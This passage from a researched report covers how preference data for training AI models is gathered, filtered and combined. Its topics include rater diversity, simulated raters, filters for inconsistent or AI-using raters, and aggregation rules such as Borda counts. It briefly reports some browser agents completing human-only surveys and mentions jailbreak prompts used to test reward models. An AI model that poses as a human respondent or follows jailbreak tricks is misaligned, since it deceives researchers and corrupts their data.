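| Self-expression | 59.0% | 61.5% | 87.1% |
| Secular-rational | 51.0% | 51.9% | 64.0% |

The varied answers gave the best result in 31 of 32 combinations of value, model and training method. The simulated rater was perfectly consistent, yet the models still learned little from ordinary sampling, which is strong evidence that preferences don't show when the answers are similar. The evidence is weaker for real raters, who care about much besides these values. Deliberately varied answers also cause disagreement, so the share of split votes in such a dataset will probably overstate how often people disagree about a model's ordinary answers.

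### Whom Community Alignment reached

The researchers used this method to build Community Alignment, a dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 raters in the same five countries. A data-labelling company hired the raters in two waves in 2025 and paid them $28 to $90 an hour. The raters chose among four answers according to their own opinions and explained 44% of their choices. About two thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts, so disagreement on individual prompts is visible. If raters were assigned at random, though, a group making up 10% of the pool would be missing from about a third of the prompts with exactly ten raters.

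Meta wanted the raters to match each country's users of generative AI on age, gender, ethnicity and education, but it reports that this failed in places. In India, 69% of the raters were men. People over 55 had trouble with the rating software and needed help by video call. The English requirement probably made it harder to recruit people with less schooling. Among the American raters, 42% had at least started a graduate degree and only 8% had no education beyond secondary school.

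The second wave targeted the missing groups. The researchers then selected balanced subsets totaling 2,215 people, which left out 39% of the raters. The subsets match their targets only on age, gender and ethnicity. In the American subset, 34% of people leaned left and 15% leaned right, a slightly wider gap than in the full American sample. AI users as a group may also lean left. But if attitudes predict ratings better than demographic traits do, this political imbalance could matter more than the ones the researchers corrected.

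### What a balanced pool can still miss

Quotas control how many people from each group take part, but not which members of the group sign up. A 60-year-old who rates chatbot answers online is probably more at ease with technology than most people of that age, and giving such raters extra weight amplifies their untypical views. Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that PRISM leans towards English-speaking crowdworkers. A developer can check for this problem by including a few questions from a national survey and comparing the raters' answers with the published results for the same age group. If the answers differ a lot, it is worth paying for a smaller sample from a polling company.

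Members of the same group also disagree with each other. In Meta's survey, the two value scales explained much more of the variation within countries than between them, so one Brazilian rater cannot represent Brazil. Critics of demographic balancing are right that it can encourage developers to treat one rater as representative of a group. But the finding is a poor reason to keep the pool narrow, because a developer who wants the range of opinion within a group needs more raters from it.

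A diverse rater pool can still lack expertise. In DICES, trust and safety experts disagreed with the crowd's majority label on 34% of conversations. The experts chose "unsafe" and the crowd "safe" in 30% of all conversations, and the reverse happened in 4%. The experts may have recognised violations that the crowd overlooked, since they write the rating guidelines, or they may just have been stricter. Expert panels are narrow by nature, so a developer needs both kinds of pool, with the broad one judging values and how cautious an answer should be.

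### Simulated raters

Recruiting so many people is slow, and some researchers have tried to simulate them. *Demographic Pluralism* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) estimates how a country's people would answer a survey question without using any survey answers. A language model chooses the traits that matter for the question, and the system combines them into groups using public statistics. The model then writes a persona and several viewpoints for each group, since the members of a group disagree. A language model answers the question from each viewpoint, and the system averages the answers within each group and then across groups.

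Across four models and two sets of questions, the error was 8.4% to 26.4% lower than an earlier method's, but it was still large. On the main set, which covers 131 countries, the best version's average distance from real opinion was 0.27 to 0.29, depending on the model. For a yes-or-no question, that is roughly the distance between a 50–50 and an 80–20 split, or more.

Giving every group the same weight worked slightly better than weighting groups by their share of the population. If the simulated groups were accurate, population weights should have worked better, because the target was the whole population's opinion. Wu and colleagues found larger errors for groups with more weight, which helps explain the result but also suggests that the simulated groups are unreliable. The weights are also rough, since they assume that traits such as age and education are unrelated.

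This test used survey questions with fixed options. Evidence from rating tasks is more discouraging. *The Impact of Annotator Personas on LLM Behavior Across the Perspectivism Spectrum* (2025) found that models trained on simulated raters' labels did worse on human labels. In one version of its test on abusive conversations, six of eight personas matched no human rater. Orlikowski and colleagues also doubt that current models can simulate how groups differ. Simulated groups are probably more useful for planning. They could help find prompts that might divide people or draft varied answers, and real people would then do the rating.

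### Public consultations

A developer can also ask the public what rules a model should follow. The Collective Intelligence Project's *AI Risk Prioritization* reports that in June 2023, 1,000 demographically representative Americans submitted and ranked statements about making AI safe. OpenAI had agreed in advance to respond to the results. In Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), researchers gathered principles from the public and trained a model to follow them. Principles are easier to inspect than thousands of votes, but people may not apply the principles they state. In PRISM, what participants called important in the survey correlated only weakly with how they later judged real answers.

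OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) combined the two approaches. About 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked four answers to each of up to 20 contested prompts and explained their choices. As in Meta's work, three of the answers expressed deliberately different opinions. A language model then ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec, OpenAI's published description of how its models should behave. Its rankings agreed with those of participants about 80% of the time. Disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. The ranking model's earlier training on human preference data may have raised the agreement.

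OpenAI adopted some of the changes the results suggested, deferred others and rejected the rest. It argued that individual rankings cannot reveal risks such as large-scale political manipulation. This is fair, but it leaves the final decision with the company, which did not ask participants whether the proposals reflected their views. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes such consultations as a continuing investment.

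Minority views can also disappear when a developer condenses the public's answers. Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026), in *CoVal*, turned criteria that the same participants had written and rated into rubrics for 986 prompts. The full version averages about 15 criteria per prompt, some of which conflict. The core version keeps at most four compatible, highly rated ones, and the researchers acknowledge that it often reflects the pool's dominant views. For a prompt about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, the full rubric had one criterion for including relevant Islamic context and another for avoiding religious commentary unless the user wanted it. The core rubric has neither. In a later test, both versions predicted individual choices a little over 60% of the time, so comparing their accuracy would not have shown that anything was missing.

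## Filtering unreliable ratings without discarding minority views

Minority views can also disappear when a developer removes bad ratings. Every large project attracts some people who guess, rush or hand the task to a chatbot, and the developer has to remove their ratings. But many filters flag raters whose answers differ from what the developer expected or from other raters' answers, so they can also flag careful people with unusual opinions.

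### Entry tests, attention checks and known answers

The easiest way to screen raters is by approval rate, the share of their past tasks that clients accepted. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) surveyed people about drones on Prolific and Mechanical Turk, admitting only those with a rate above 98%. In the basic survey, they still suspected 8% of participants on Prolific and 83.7% on Mechanical Turk of using AI. A high approval rate therefore offers little protection, perhaps because clients often accept work they have doubts about.

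A short graded trial is better if it tests raters' skill and care rather than their agreement with the researchers, which OpenAI's trial for InstructGPT partly tested. The data contain no ratings from people excluded at this stage, so the loss of their opinions is harder to notice than any later loss.

Attention checks, such as "select 'disagree' below", catch people who click without reading. Language models pass them easily, so Xu and Malkin also asked two odd open questions. When asked whom they would most like to have dinner with, 16 of the 46 participants suspected of using AI named a scientist, compared with one of the other 153. When asked the shape of a red ball, most suspected AI users answered "sphere" or "spherical", while most other people said "round" or "circle". Both questions provide clues, but nobody should be removed just for answering "sphere", which is correct.

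Surprisingly, only 67% of the suspected AI users answered an ordinary comprehension question correctly, compared with 91% of the others. The suspected AI users may have used AI for the written answers and clicked through the rest. But excluding everyone who answered the question incorrectly would have removed about 15 suspected AI users and 14 other people.

Items with known answers test whether a rater can do the job. Suppose a rater must get at least eight of ten two-way comparisons right to pass. Someone who guesses passes 5% of the time and someone with 90% accuracy passes 93% of the time, but someone with 75% accuracy passes only 53% of the time, so ten items are too few to judge middling raters fairly. Suppose also that three of the ten are questions of value, such as whether a blunt answer is better than a gentle one, and the answer key records the researchers' opinion. A careful rater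 with the opposite opinion can score at most seven, so they will always fail.

### Repeated items

Ghafouri and colleagues suggest checking raters against their own earlier answers by repeating 5 to 8% of each person's items, with at least 20 other items before each repeat. In their example, repeating 5% of 10,000 ratings at 50 cents each adds $250 to a $5,000 budget.

The recommended 15 to 20 repeats per person are enough to expose only the worst cases. With 20 repeats, the margin of error is about 22 percentage points, which is too wide to distinguish a rater who guesses, and matches their earlier choices 50% of the time, from one who picks the same answer 70% of the time, and matches 58% of the time. Raters can also pass without reading by always choosing the answer on the left or always choosing the longer one. Reversing the order of the answers would expose only the first habit.

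Asking raters to justify their choices is a poor way to identify unreliable ratings. In *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026), 50 Prolific participants compared chatbot answers and explained each choice. On four trials per person, the explanation page presented the answer they had rejected as the one they had chosen. Participants noticed only 9% of the 200 swaps. One participant chose a sensible account of why Lucifer is called the morning star, then praised the accuracy of the rejected answer, which said Lucifer was a planet.

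People can write a fluent defence of a choice they did not make, so a good explanation is weak evidence of a settled preference. This does not prove that the original choices were random, because nobody had to choose again. Some people also noticed a swap without objecting, and 40% showed some awareness of the trick.

### Raters who contradict themselves

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for contradictions in PRISM and in the harm ratings from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026). In *PluriHarms*, 100 people each rated 150 requests to a chatbot from 0 (harmless) to 100 (extremely harmful). Many of the requests were chosen because they were borderline.

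In the PRISM dataset, one participant scored the same exchange three times, giving it 10, 50 and 100. The user wrote "Hello", and the model returned the greeting and offered help. Ghafouri and colleagues found 44 cases in which a participant gave scores at least 15 points apart to the same model's identical answers to the same prompt. They classified the cases by reading them.

| Classification | Explanation | Cases | Average gap in points |
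|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | The rater had no real preference | 25 (57%) | 36.5 |
| Constructed preference | The rater formed a view on the spot, depending on what stood out | 14 (32%) | 33.1 |
| Measurement artefact | The rater misread the answer or misunderstood the task | 4 (9%) | 31.0 |
| Genuine but unsettled view | The rater cared about the issue but had not made up their mind | 1 (2%) | 22.0 |

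One person rated the same neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model twice, giving it 87 and 54. This person may have found it balanced one day and evasive the next, and the difference counted as a constructed preference. Another person gave 47 and 1 to a reply that only repeated the user's words, and that difference counted as an artefact.

The researchers classified all 18 cases involving greetings, thanks and similar exchanges as non-attitudes. This finding has limited value because the classification depended on whether they could imagine anyone having a stable preference about the content. PRISM participants also scored several models' opening answers together, so a greeting might receive 100 beside poor answers and 50 beside good ones. In the "Hello" case, it is probably sensible to drop the item and keep the rater. Ghafouri and colleagues similarly advise removing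 generic exchanges from preference data and giving raters an "unsure" option.

PluriHarms has no exact repeats, so the researchers compared each person's ratings of requests with nearly the same meaning. Two of these requests asked how to increase a nuclear reactor's power while defeating its safety systems. One person gave the first a rating of 100 and the second a rating of 0, and 24% of the 91 people gave the two requests ratings more than 30 points apart. Across the three pairs that the researchers considered equivalent, a person's two ratings were within 15 points of each other in 71% of cases and more than 30 points apart in 17%.

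One researcher decided which requests were equivalent, and the raters may not have agreed with those judgments. On average they rated the first reactor request 15 points more harmful than the second, so some of them may have seen a real difference in the wording.

The researchers then gave each PluriHarms rater an inconsistency score. The more consistent half rated requests 13.2 points more harmful, on average, than the less consistent half. Ghafouri and colleagues report that filtering out inconsistent raters reverses the majority's harm judgment for 18.6% of requests. If that is right, such a filter would noticeably change which requests a model refuses.

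### Checking the case for filtering

Both headline figures overstate the effect of the filter. The 13.2 points are the difference between the two halves of the pool, so removing the less consistent half would raise the average by half as much, about 6.6 points.

The 18.6% comes from simulations that repeatedly drew five raters and took a majority vote on whether a request scored above 50. Compared with draws from the whole pool, the verdict changed for 17 requests when only consistent raters voted and for 11 when only inconsistent ones did. The 17 changes are 11.3% of the 150 requests, and the published figure seems to be based on the sum of the two counts. The dataset also contains many borderline requests, whose verdicts flip easily. Removing a random half of the raters would show how many flips come from chance alone.

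The bigger problem is the inconsistency score itself:

inconsistency = variance of a rater's scores within one theme / variance expected in random sets of that rater's scores

Measuring consistency by the variance of a person's scores within a theme, such as self-harm or privacy, penalises people for distinguishing mild requests from serious ones. Requests on the same theme differ in how harmful they are, because Li and colleagues generated versions at eleven levels of harm. If one person scores five requests about weapons 90, 95, 95, 100 and 100, and another scores them 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100, the variances are 14 and 800. The second person looks far less consistent, yet both might give the same scores a week later.

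Scores near the top of the scale also have less room to vary. On a scale from 0 to 100, scores with an average of m have a variance of at most m × (100 − m), which is 2,500 when the average is 50 but 900 when it is 90. Dividing by the rater's overall variance corrects part of this, but it does not help with a strict rater who gives nearly 100 to everything in a dangerous theme and low scores to harmless requests elsewhere. This rater gets a high average and a low inconsistency score.

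Ghafouri and colleagues found a correlation of −0.65 between inconsistency and average harm ratings, and concluded that inconsistent raters are more permissive. The inconsistency formula could produce much of that correlation even if no raters contradicted themselves. A fairer test would repeat borderline requests word for word and compare raters with similar average ratings.

The two inconsistency rates for PRISM also need explaining. In the main results, 136 of 683 similar pairs (20%) had scores at least 15 points apart. In a robustness check with the same similarity threshold, 24,138 of 43,933 pairs (55%) did. The claim that the typical PRISM rater is inconsistent on 56% of similar pairs appears to come from this larger set.

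The larger set probably matched only the prompts, while the smaller one also required similar answers. Four answers to an opening message make six pairs, or about 48,000 pairs across PRISM's 8,011 conversations. If so, the 55% mostly reflects people who preferred one model's answer to another's, which the ratings were meant to capture. The 20% is more relevant but still too broad, because the prompt or the answer differed in 71 of the 136 inconsistent pairs. Without a count of exact repeats that received consistent scores, we don't know how often people contradict themselves on identical material.

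Ghafouri and colleagues also did not train a reward model on the filtered ratings, and they acknowledge that filtering might not improve one. Their examples are good reasons to include repeated items in every project, but the evidence does not justify removing half of a pool by this score.

### Timing

Very short completion times catch people who click through without reading, but they are a poor sign of AI use. In Xu and Malkin's survey, suspected AI users took a median of 607 seconds, compared with 372 for everyone else, although the difference was not statistically significant.

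*Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 155 researchers, of whom 100 had collected written answers from crowdworkers. Forty-four had noticed AI use, and 28 of those cited unusually fast work as a sign. Speed can also come from experience, so a developer should check how a fast rater did on questions with known answers before removing that rater.

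### AI use and shared accounts

Xu and Malkin identified most suspected AI users from a log of what they copied and pasted. They flagged people who copied text from the survey and pasted at least ten words from elsewhere, people who pasted at least once per open question, and people who admitted using AI. On Mechanical Turk, 39% admitted using AI, while nobody on Prolific did.

In the basic survey, 41% of the Mechanical Turk participants had closely related internet addresses, compared with none on Prolific. That may mean one person ran several accounts or a group worked together. Housemates and colleagues in one office also share addresses, so this pattern justifies a closer look but doesn't prove fraud.

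These figures are from summer 2025, and each group had only about 50 people. The 95% ranges are 3% to 19% for Prolific and 71% to 91% for Mechanical Turk, so the gap between the platforms is far too large to be due to chance. Xu and Malkin could not confirm who had used AI.

Raters who use a chatbot leave fewer traces in preference comparisons than in surveys, because they can copy two answers into the chatbot, ask which is better and click on its choice without pasting anything back. If the developer requires a short written reason for some comparisons, it can log whether raters paste text. But this can disadvantage people who write in a second language. They may paste in a translation or corrected grammar, which looks the same in the log as an opinion the chatbot invented. Community Alignment required explanations in English, so a strict rule against pasting would probably have been hardest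 on the raters least comfortable in English.

Judging AI use by style is also risky. When two researchers read the responses in Xu and Malkin's study without the log, they passed 11 people the log had flagged and suspected six it had not. Among the researchers in Velutharambath and colleagues' survey who had noticed AI use, 64% relied on AI-like style to identify it, and 39% had rejected people's work.

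Attempts to prevent AI use have had mixed results. When Xu and Malkin disabled pasting on Mechanical Turk, they estimated that at least 27.5% of participants still used AI. A new problem also appeared, with 29% giving worthless answers such as "traffic jam" to a question about data policy. On Prolific, asking participants not to use AI coincided with a fall from four suspected users in 50 to none. The difference is too small to be sure that asking worked, but such a request is easy to add.

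In February 2026, the researchers also tested browser agents, AI systems that can complete a whole survey alone. When the survey asked for human answers only, the Gemini and Claude agents refused every time, while Perplexity's completed it in seven of 30 attempts. Overall, the agents admitted to being AI in 61 of the 63 surveys they completed. Newer agents may behave differently, and someone determined to cheat could tell an agent to lie.

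Some developers openly let raters use AI. Raters for *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) could use search engines and leading language models to check whether answers were correct. This makes sense for facts, but a rating of tone or values is useless if it comes from a chatbot. *Evaluating LLM-Contaminated Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (2025) proposes scoring people's ratings by how much information they add beyond AI answers. Raters who copy a chatbot should score badly, but so may raters whose honest opinions match the chatbot's.

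### Removing outliers

The last filter usually removes the raters who agree least with everyone else. It catches people who guess or read the scale backwards, but a strict cut-off can also remove raters who hold minority views.

Suppose 80% of a rater pool belongs to one group and 20% to another. Raters match members of their own group on 90% of questions. The groups hold opposite views on 30% of questions, and on those a rater matches members of the other group only 10% of the time. On the rest, raters match both groups equally often. Members of the larger group then agree with the rest of the pool 85% of the time, members of the smaller group 71%, and raters who guess at random 50%. A cut-off of 60% agreement removes only the guessers, but a cut-off of 75% also removes the entire smaller group.

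Sometimes the filter achieves little either way. Removing the seven most unusual physicians from HealthBench barely changed how often the rest disagreed.

### Dawid-Skene and the problem of inferred accuracy

Instead of removing raters, a developer can give them different weights. The classic method, which Dawid and Skene published in 1979, estimates each rater's accuracy without an answer key. *DAiSEE* (2016), a dataset of video clips, describes the procedure in steps that amount to this:

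1. Estimate the correct label for each item from everyone's votes.
2. Treat those labels as correct and calculate each rater's error rate.
3. Estimate the labels again, giving more weight to raters with fewer errors.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimates settle.

Suppose three raters with accuracies of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6 judge whether an answer is safe. The strong rater says it is, and the two weak ones say it isn't. If both labels were equally likely beforehand, the odds that it is safe are:

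(0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4) / (0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6) = 0.144 / 0.036 = 4 to 1

A majority vote would have called the answer unsafe. By the same arithmetic, one rater with an accuracy of 0.9 outweighs up to five raters with an accuracy of 0.6. This weighting improves on a majority vote when the accuracies are right. The full method also estimates each rater's accuracy separately for each label, because some raters miss unsafe answers and others flag safe ones.

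The method can underrate the accuracy of a minority because it infers accuracy from agreement. *A General Model for Aggregating Annotations* (2023) calls this "a popularity contest for labels". Suppose ten raters make no mistakes, eight from one group and two from another. All ten agree on 60 answers out of 100, and the groups disagree on the other 40. The first estimate of the correct answers follows the eight, so they appear 100% accurate and the other two only 60%. If we cap the eight raters' estimated accuracy at 99%, the smaller group's share of the total voting weight falls from 20% to about 2%.

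The effect is strongest when few people judge each answer. If both members of the smaller group and one member of the larger group rate an answer, the smaller group wins a majority vote. Dawid-Skene instead favours the larger group's single vote by 44 to 1, so the minority loses even the few decisions it would have won by chance. The method can likewise give less weight to an expert who notices an error that most lay raters miss.

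*NUTMEG* (2025) addresses this by estimating raters' competence while allowing groups to have different correct labels. In the example, the two members of the smaller group always agree with each other, so the method has no basis for lowering their estimated competence. *NUTMEG* reports that the method removes spam and recovers the groups' separate labels in artificial and real data. However, the developer has to know which groups matter, and agreement between two people is weak evidence of competence. Neither method works on data like InstructGPT's, where most comparisons had only one rater.

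### Filters on the labels

A developer can also filter labels rather than raters, commonly by dropping pairs of answers on which raters disagree. This makes opinion look more uniform than it is. If 70% of people prefer answer A to answer B and three raters judge each pair, all three choose A 34.3% of the time and B 2.7% of the time. Keeping only unanimous pairs therefore turns a 70/30 split into about 93/7.

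Label smoothing keeps every comparison but treats each as slightly uncertain. With ε as the assumed share of wrong labels:

smoothed penalty = (1 − ε) × penalty for the recorded choice + ε × penalty for the opposite choice

This stops a reward model from becoming extremely confident about a single vote. A different formula, which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives for direct preference optimisation, tries to recover what the labels would have been without errors:

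corrected penalty = [(1 − ε) × penalty for the recorded choice − ε × penalty for the opposite choice] / (1 − 2ε)

When ε is 0.5, the denominator is zero, because labels that are wrong half the time carry no information. The guide suggests that ε is between 0.05 and 0.2 for most real data. The table shows how each treatment affects the 70/30 split if training reaches its ideal end point.

| Treatment | Share for A that the model learns | Reward gap | Odds of A over B in the trained model (β = 0.1) |
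|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothing, ε = 0.1 | 66% | 0.66 | 760 to 1 |
| None | 70% | 0.85 | 4,780 to 1 |
| Correction, ε = 0.1 | 75% | 1.10 | 59,000 to 1 |
| Correction, ε = 0.2 | 83% | 1.61 | 9.8 million to 1 |
| Only unanimous pairs of three votes | 93% | 2.54 | 109 billion to 1 |

The correction rightly widens the gap if the votes for B are mistakes. But if they reflect a settled minority view, it treats some of those votes as errors, and an ε of 0.3 would erase that view completely.

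Other losses don't require knowing the error rate. With a symmetric loss, the penalties for a choice and its opposite add up to a constant, so flipping a fixed share of labels shrinks the differences between models without changing which is best. *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (2025) tests this on pairs of handwritten digits with 10 to 40% of the labels flipped at random. Each pair of digits has a right answer, unlike many pairs of chatbot replies.

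### How much noise a reward model can tolerate

Reward models seem to work well despite random labeling errors. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), a model trained on HelpSteer2 stayed competitive when 25% of its labels were randomly corrupted. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) found that its predicted trend still held when 33.6% of 300,000 labels were wrong, though it suggests that noisy data may need more comparisons. In *PaTaRM* (2025), however, the peak performance of a standard Bradley-Terry model fell steadily as more labels were flipped, while another design did best with 10 to 20% of them flipped.

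Wu flipped labels in Anthropic's data and trained two small reward models on it, looking for damage that might not show up in accuracy. With 10% of labels flipped, the smaller model's accuracy dropped by only 0.9 percentage points. But its average reward gap halved at a flip rate of 16%, and the larger model's halved at 33%. A smaller gap matters less than the order of the answers and is not necessarily harmful, because a developer can compensate for it with a lower KL penalty.

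Wu found that flipping the labels on the 30% of pairs with the closest scores nearly destroyed the signal, while flipping the 30% with the widest gaps left it largely intact. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) argues that real noise is concentrated on complex or ambiguous prompts, where close calls are common. Tests with random flips therefore probably understate the harm from real errors. They also don't show what happens when the "errors" are one group's consistent opinions.

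### Deciding whom to remove

Collecting more ratings can mostly make up for random errors. If random errors flip a fraction ε of ratings, a project needs roughly 1 / (1 − 2ε)² times as many ratings for the same precision, or about 1.6 times as many at 10% and 2.8 times at 20%. But extra ratings can't restore the views of people the filter removed, so when the evidence against a rater is weak, it is usually better to keep them.

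The order of the tests matters:

1. Test raters against themselves, using repeated items and reversed answers. Someone who fails badly is guessing or has no settled view.
2. Test them against facts, using planted errors that nobody could reasonably dispute. This catches people who are consistent but careless, such as those who always pick the longer answer.
3. Compare them with the majority last, and treat disagreement as a reason to read their explanations or interview them. Someone who passed the first two tests should normally stay.

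Evidence of AI use or a shared account can justify removal at any stage, but the rater should have a chance to explain it.

The developer should then check which raters the filter removed. Suppose it removed 30 of 300 raters, including nine of the 30 members of one group. It would have removed 30% of that group and 8% of everyone else, a difference that is very unlikely to be due to chance. If the nine missed planted errors, they may have needed clearer instructions or a translation. If they only disagreed with the majority, the developer should return them to the pool.

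Comparing demographic groups is not enough to show whether a filter removes minority views. Ghafouri and colleagues found that traits such as age, income and politics barely predicted which raters would count as inconsistent, yet their filter would have removed mostly people with milder views of harm. Comparing the average ratings before and after filtering would reveal that shift. The most direct test is to train one reward model on all the ratings and another on the filtered ones, then compare how well each predicts the choices of new raters from every group.

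## Combining ratings that disagree into one reward

Raters who pass every reasonable filter will still disagree, but a standard reward model gives each answer a single score. The developer therefore needs an aggregation rule to turn several ratings of one answer into a training label or a reward. Training on the same ratings with different aggregation rules can produce very different models.

### Two groups and three answers

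Suppose 60% of people belong to one group and 40% to another, and everyone values three answers on a scale from 0 (useless) to 1 (ideal).

| | Answer A | Answer B | Answer C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value to the 60% group | 1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Value to the 40% group | 0 | 0.9 | 1 |
| Average value | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| Value to the worse-off group | 0 | 0.9 | 0 |

B is nearly ideal for everyone, but A wins the pairwise votes. A beats B by 60% to 40% because the larger group slightly prefers it, and beats C by the same margin. Each person's vote counts equally however strong their preference, so the larger group's mild preference for A over B outweighs the smaller group's strong preference for B over A.

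If raters compare every pair equally often, the Bradley-Terry formula gives A a reward of about 0.27, B 0 and C −0.27. Suppose the starting model gave the three answers equally often and training reached the optimum with a KL penalty weight of 0.1. The trained model would then give A 93% of the time. The average value would be 0.62, and the smaller group would get only 0.06.

The table shows what the main rules would choose, assuming that raters vote firmly and that any scores or predictions are accurate.

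| Rule | Procedure | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | Label each pair with the answer most raters preferred | A |
| Keeping every rating | Train on each rater's choice separately | A |
| Soft labels | Train on the share of raters who preferred each answer | A |
| Mean | Train on the average of the raters' scores | B |
| Predicted distribution | Estimate the spread of values for each answer and pick the one with the best low-end value | B |
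| Max-min | Estimate a reward for each group and maximise that of the worst-off group | B |
| Jury | Decide who sits on a jury, predict each member's score and combine them | B, if each group has half the seats |
| Personal rewards | Predict each user's own score | A for the larger group, C for the smaller |

### What a standard reward model computes

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove that a Bradley-Terry reward model ranks answers by their Borda count, a measure from voting theory:

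Borda count of an answer = average probability that a rater prefers it to another answer

In the example, A has a Borda count of 60%, B 50% and C 40%. The proof covers any influence on ratings that the reward model has no information about, including who the rater was.

The Borda count ranks answers in the same order as their average value if raters' departures from the average follow the same pattern for every answer. Random errors come fairly close to meeting this condition, so the standard method works well when raters differ only by random error. Differences in perspective often violate it, as in the example, where everyone agrees about B but the groups disagree about A and C. Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average value from comparisons alone, no matter how many comparisons are collected.

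One paper gives the example of an assistant that helps American students apply to college. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a form of aid for low-income students. Training the assistant with a reward model based on these users' votes would lead it to leave the grant out. Most users would save a little time, but low-income students would lose information they might need to afford college.

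The Borda count also gives raters a reason to misreport their preferences. Suppose the smaller group in the example falsely claims to prefer B to C. B then wins every comparison with C, so its Borda count rises to 70% and overtakes A's. The group gets an answer worth 0.9 to it instead of one worth nothing. Paid raters have little to gain from this, but an organised group of users voting on a chatbot's answers might have more.

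### How much value voting can lose

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, study how large the loss can get. They define a method's distortion as the largest possible value of this ratio:

best achievable average value / average value under the trained model

Choosing A over B in the example gives a ratio of 0.9 / 0.6, or 1.5.

Their analysis assumes that raters waver, especially when two answers are close in value:

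P(rater picks X over Y) = sigmoid(c × (value of X − value of Y))

The symbol c measures how decisive raters are. Inconsistent choices help here because they show how strongly people feel. Members of the larger group value A only slightly more than B and will sometimes pick B, while members of the smaller group will almost never pick A over B. A gets the highest reward only if people pick their favourite over B more than 87.5% of the time, and below that B does. Some of the inconsistency that developers try to filter out is therefore useful, at least on close calls.

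If each rater supplies only one comparison and there are many possible answers, no rule can guarantee a distortion below:

(c / 2) × (1 + e^(−c)) / (1 − e^(−c))

Gölz and colleagues also prove that RLHF without a KL penalty never exceeds the square of this number.

| Decisiveness c | Chance of picking an answer worth 1 over one worth 0 | Lowest distortion any rule can guarantee | Upper limit for RLHF without a KL penalty |
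|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 88% | 1.3 | 1.7 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.5 | 6.4 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.0 | 25 |

Keeping the model close to its starting point can make RLHF's distortion much worse, letting it grow exponentially with c. In the proof, raters mostly see comparisons with an answer C that the starting model almost never gives. The rewards for answers A and B then depend almost entirely on how often each beats C, so an answer with a few enthusiasts can outscore one that many more people find mildly useful. It is an open question how bad the distortion can get when raters compare answers drawn from the starting model itself.

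An alternative, Nash learning from human feedback, looks for a mix of answers that no other mix would beat on average in a vote. It achieves the lowest distortion any rule can guarantee, with or without a limit on how far the model may move from its starting point. But if people voted firmly, it would also choose A in the example, because A beats both of the other answers. The guarantee limits how bad the result can be, but a vote can still pass over a good compromise. All these bounds on distortion describe worst cases, so they are a poor guide to typical losses.

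### Majority votes, soft labels and averages

A majority vote takes little storage and removes many random errors, but it exaggerates the majority's preference when people really disagree. Suppose 70% of people prefer A to B. If three raters judge each pair, A wins 78% of the majority votes. If training reaches its ideal end point with a penalty weight of 0.1, the model favours A by about 400,000 to 1, compared with 4,780 to 1 if the developer keeps every vote. With five raters per pair, the odds reach about 13 million to 1.

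Keeping every rating preserves a 70/30 split between raters in the training data. It also lets the developer try another rule for combining the ratings later, or check how the reward changes without one group's ratings.

Soft labels compress the votes on each pair into a share. If p is the share of raters who preferred A, the penalty is:

−[p × log sigmoid(r_A − r_B) + (1 − p) × log sigmoid(r_B − r_A)]

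A soft label records the share of raters who preferred each response. The training penalty for a soft label is the average of the penalties for the individual votes, so soft labels and separate votes lead to the same rewards if every pair has the same number of raters. Soft labels take less storage, but they lose the record of who disagreed. Neither method preserves the split in the finished model, because later training makes it more lopsided.

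A developer can preserve disagreement among raters by training the language model to give each answer about as often as people do. Jo (2026), in *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, did this with a 1-billion-parameter Llama model and 1,506 questions from American opinion surveys. The average distance between the model's answers and the public's fell from 0.22 to 0.13 on questions outside the training set. Making the model less certain by a fixed amount, without retraining it, achieved more than half of that gain, reducing the distance to 0.17. A version trained on questions from the game show *Family Feud* lost its creative abilities. Matching human proportions makes sense for a model that simulates surveys, but it is a strange goal for an assistant. If 30% of people preferred the less popular answer, the assistant would give that answer to 30% of its users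 without knowing whether they wanted it.

Averaging requires raters to score answers instead of choosing between them. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that a reward model trained to predict scores with the smallest squared error learns the mean, so it would select B in the example. This works only if a score of 4 means the same thing from every rater. One of the three psychiatrists in the mental health study gave almost every answer a 2 for boundaries, and a mean would treat this as strong disapproval. Subtracting each rater's own average corrects for strictness, but it also hides the opinion of a rater who really did find all the answers poor.

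Raters can also manipulate an average by exaggerating. If the larger group scored B at 0 instead of 0.9, B's average would fall to 0.36 and A would win. Even when raters score honestly, averaging gives more influence to people with extreme views. That helps the students who need the Pell Grant, but Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

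### Predicting a distribution of rewards

A reward model can also estimate how much people differ over an answer. In the simplest version that Siththaranjan and colleagues tested, it gives each answer a mean μ and a standard deviation σ:

P(A beats B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²))

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns the gap into a probability. A second version assigns probabilities to a fixed set of scores, so it can represent two groups with different opinions.

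The researchers tested both on Anthropic's early data, in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. They gave the reward model no information about which instruction each rater had followed. They then checked whether it scored a harmful answer above a safe one in response to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a model into giving a harmful answer. The cautious versions in the table scored each answer by the bottom 1% of its predicted distribution.

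| Reward model | Preferred the harmful answer | Matched raters on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
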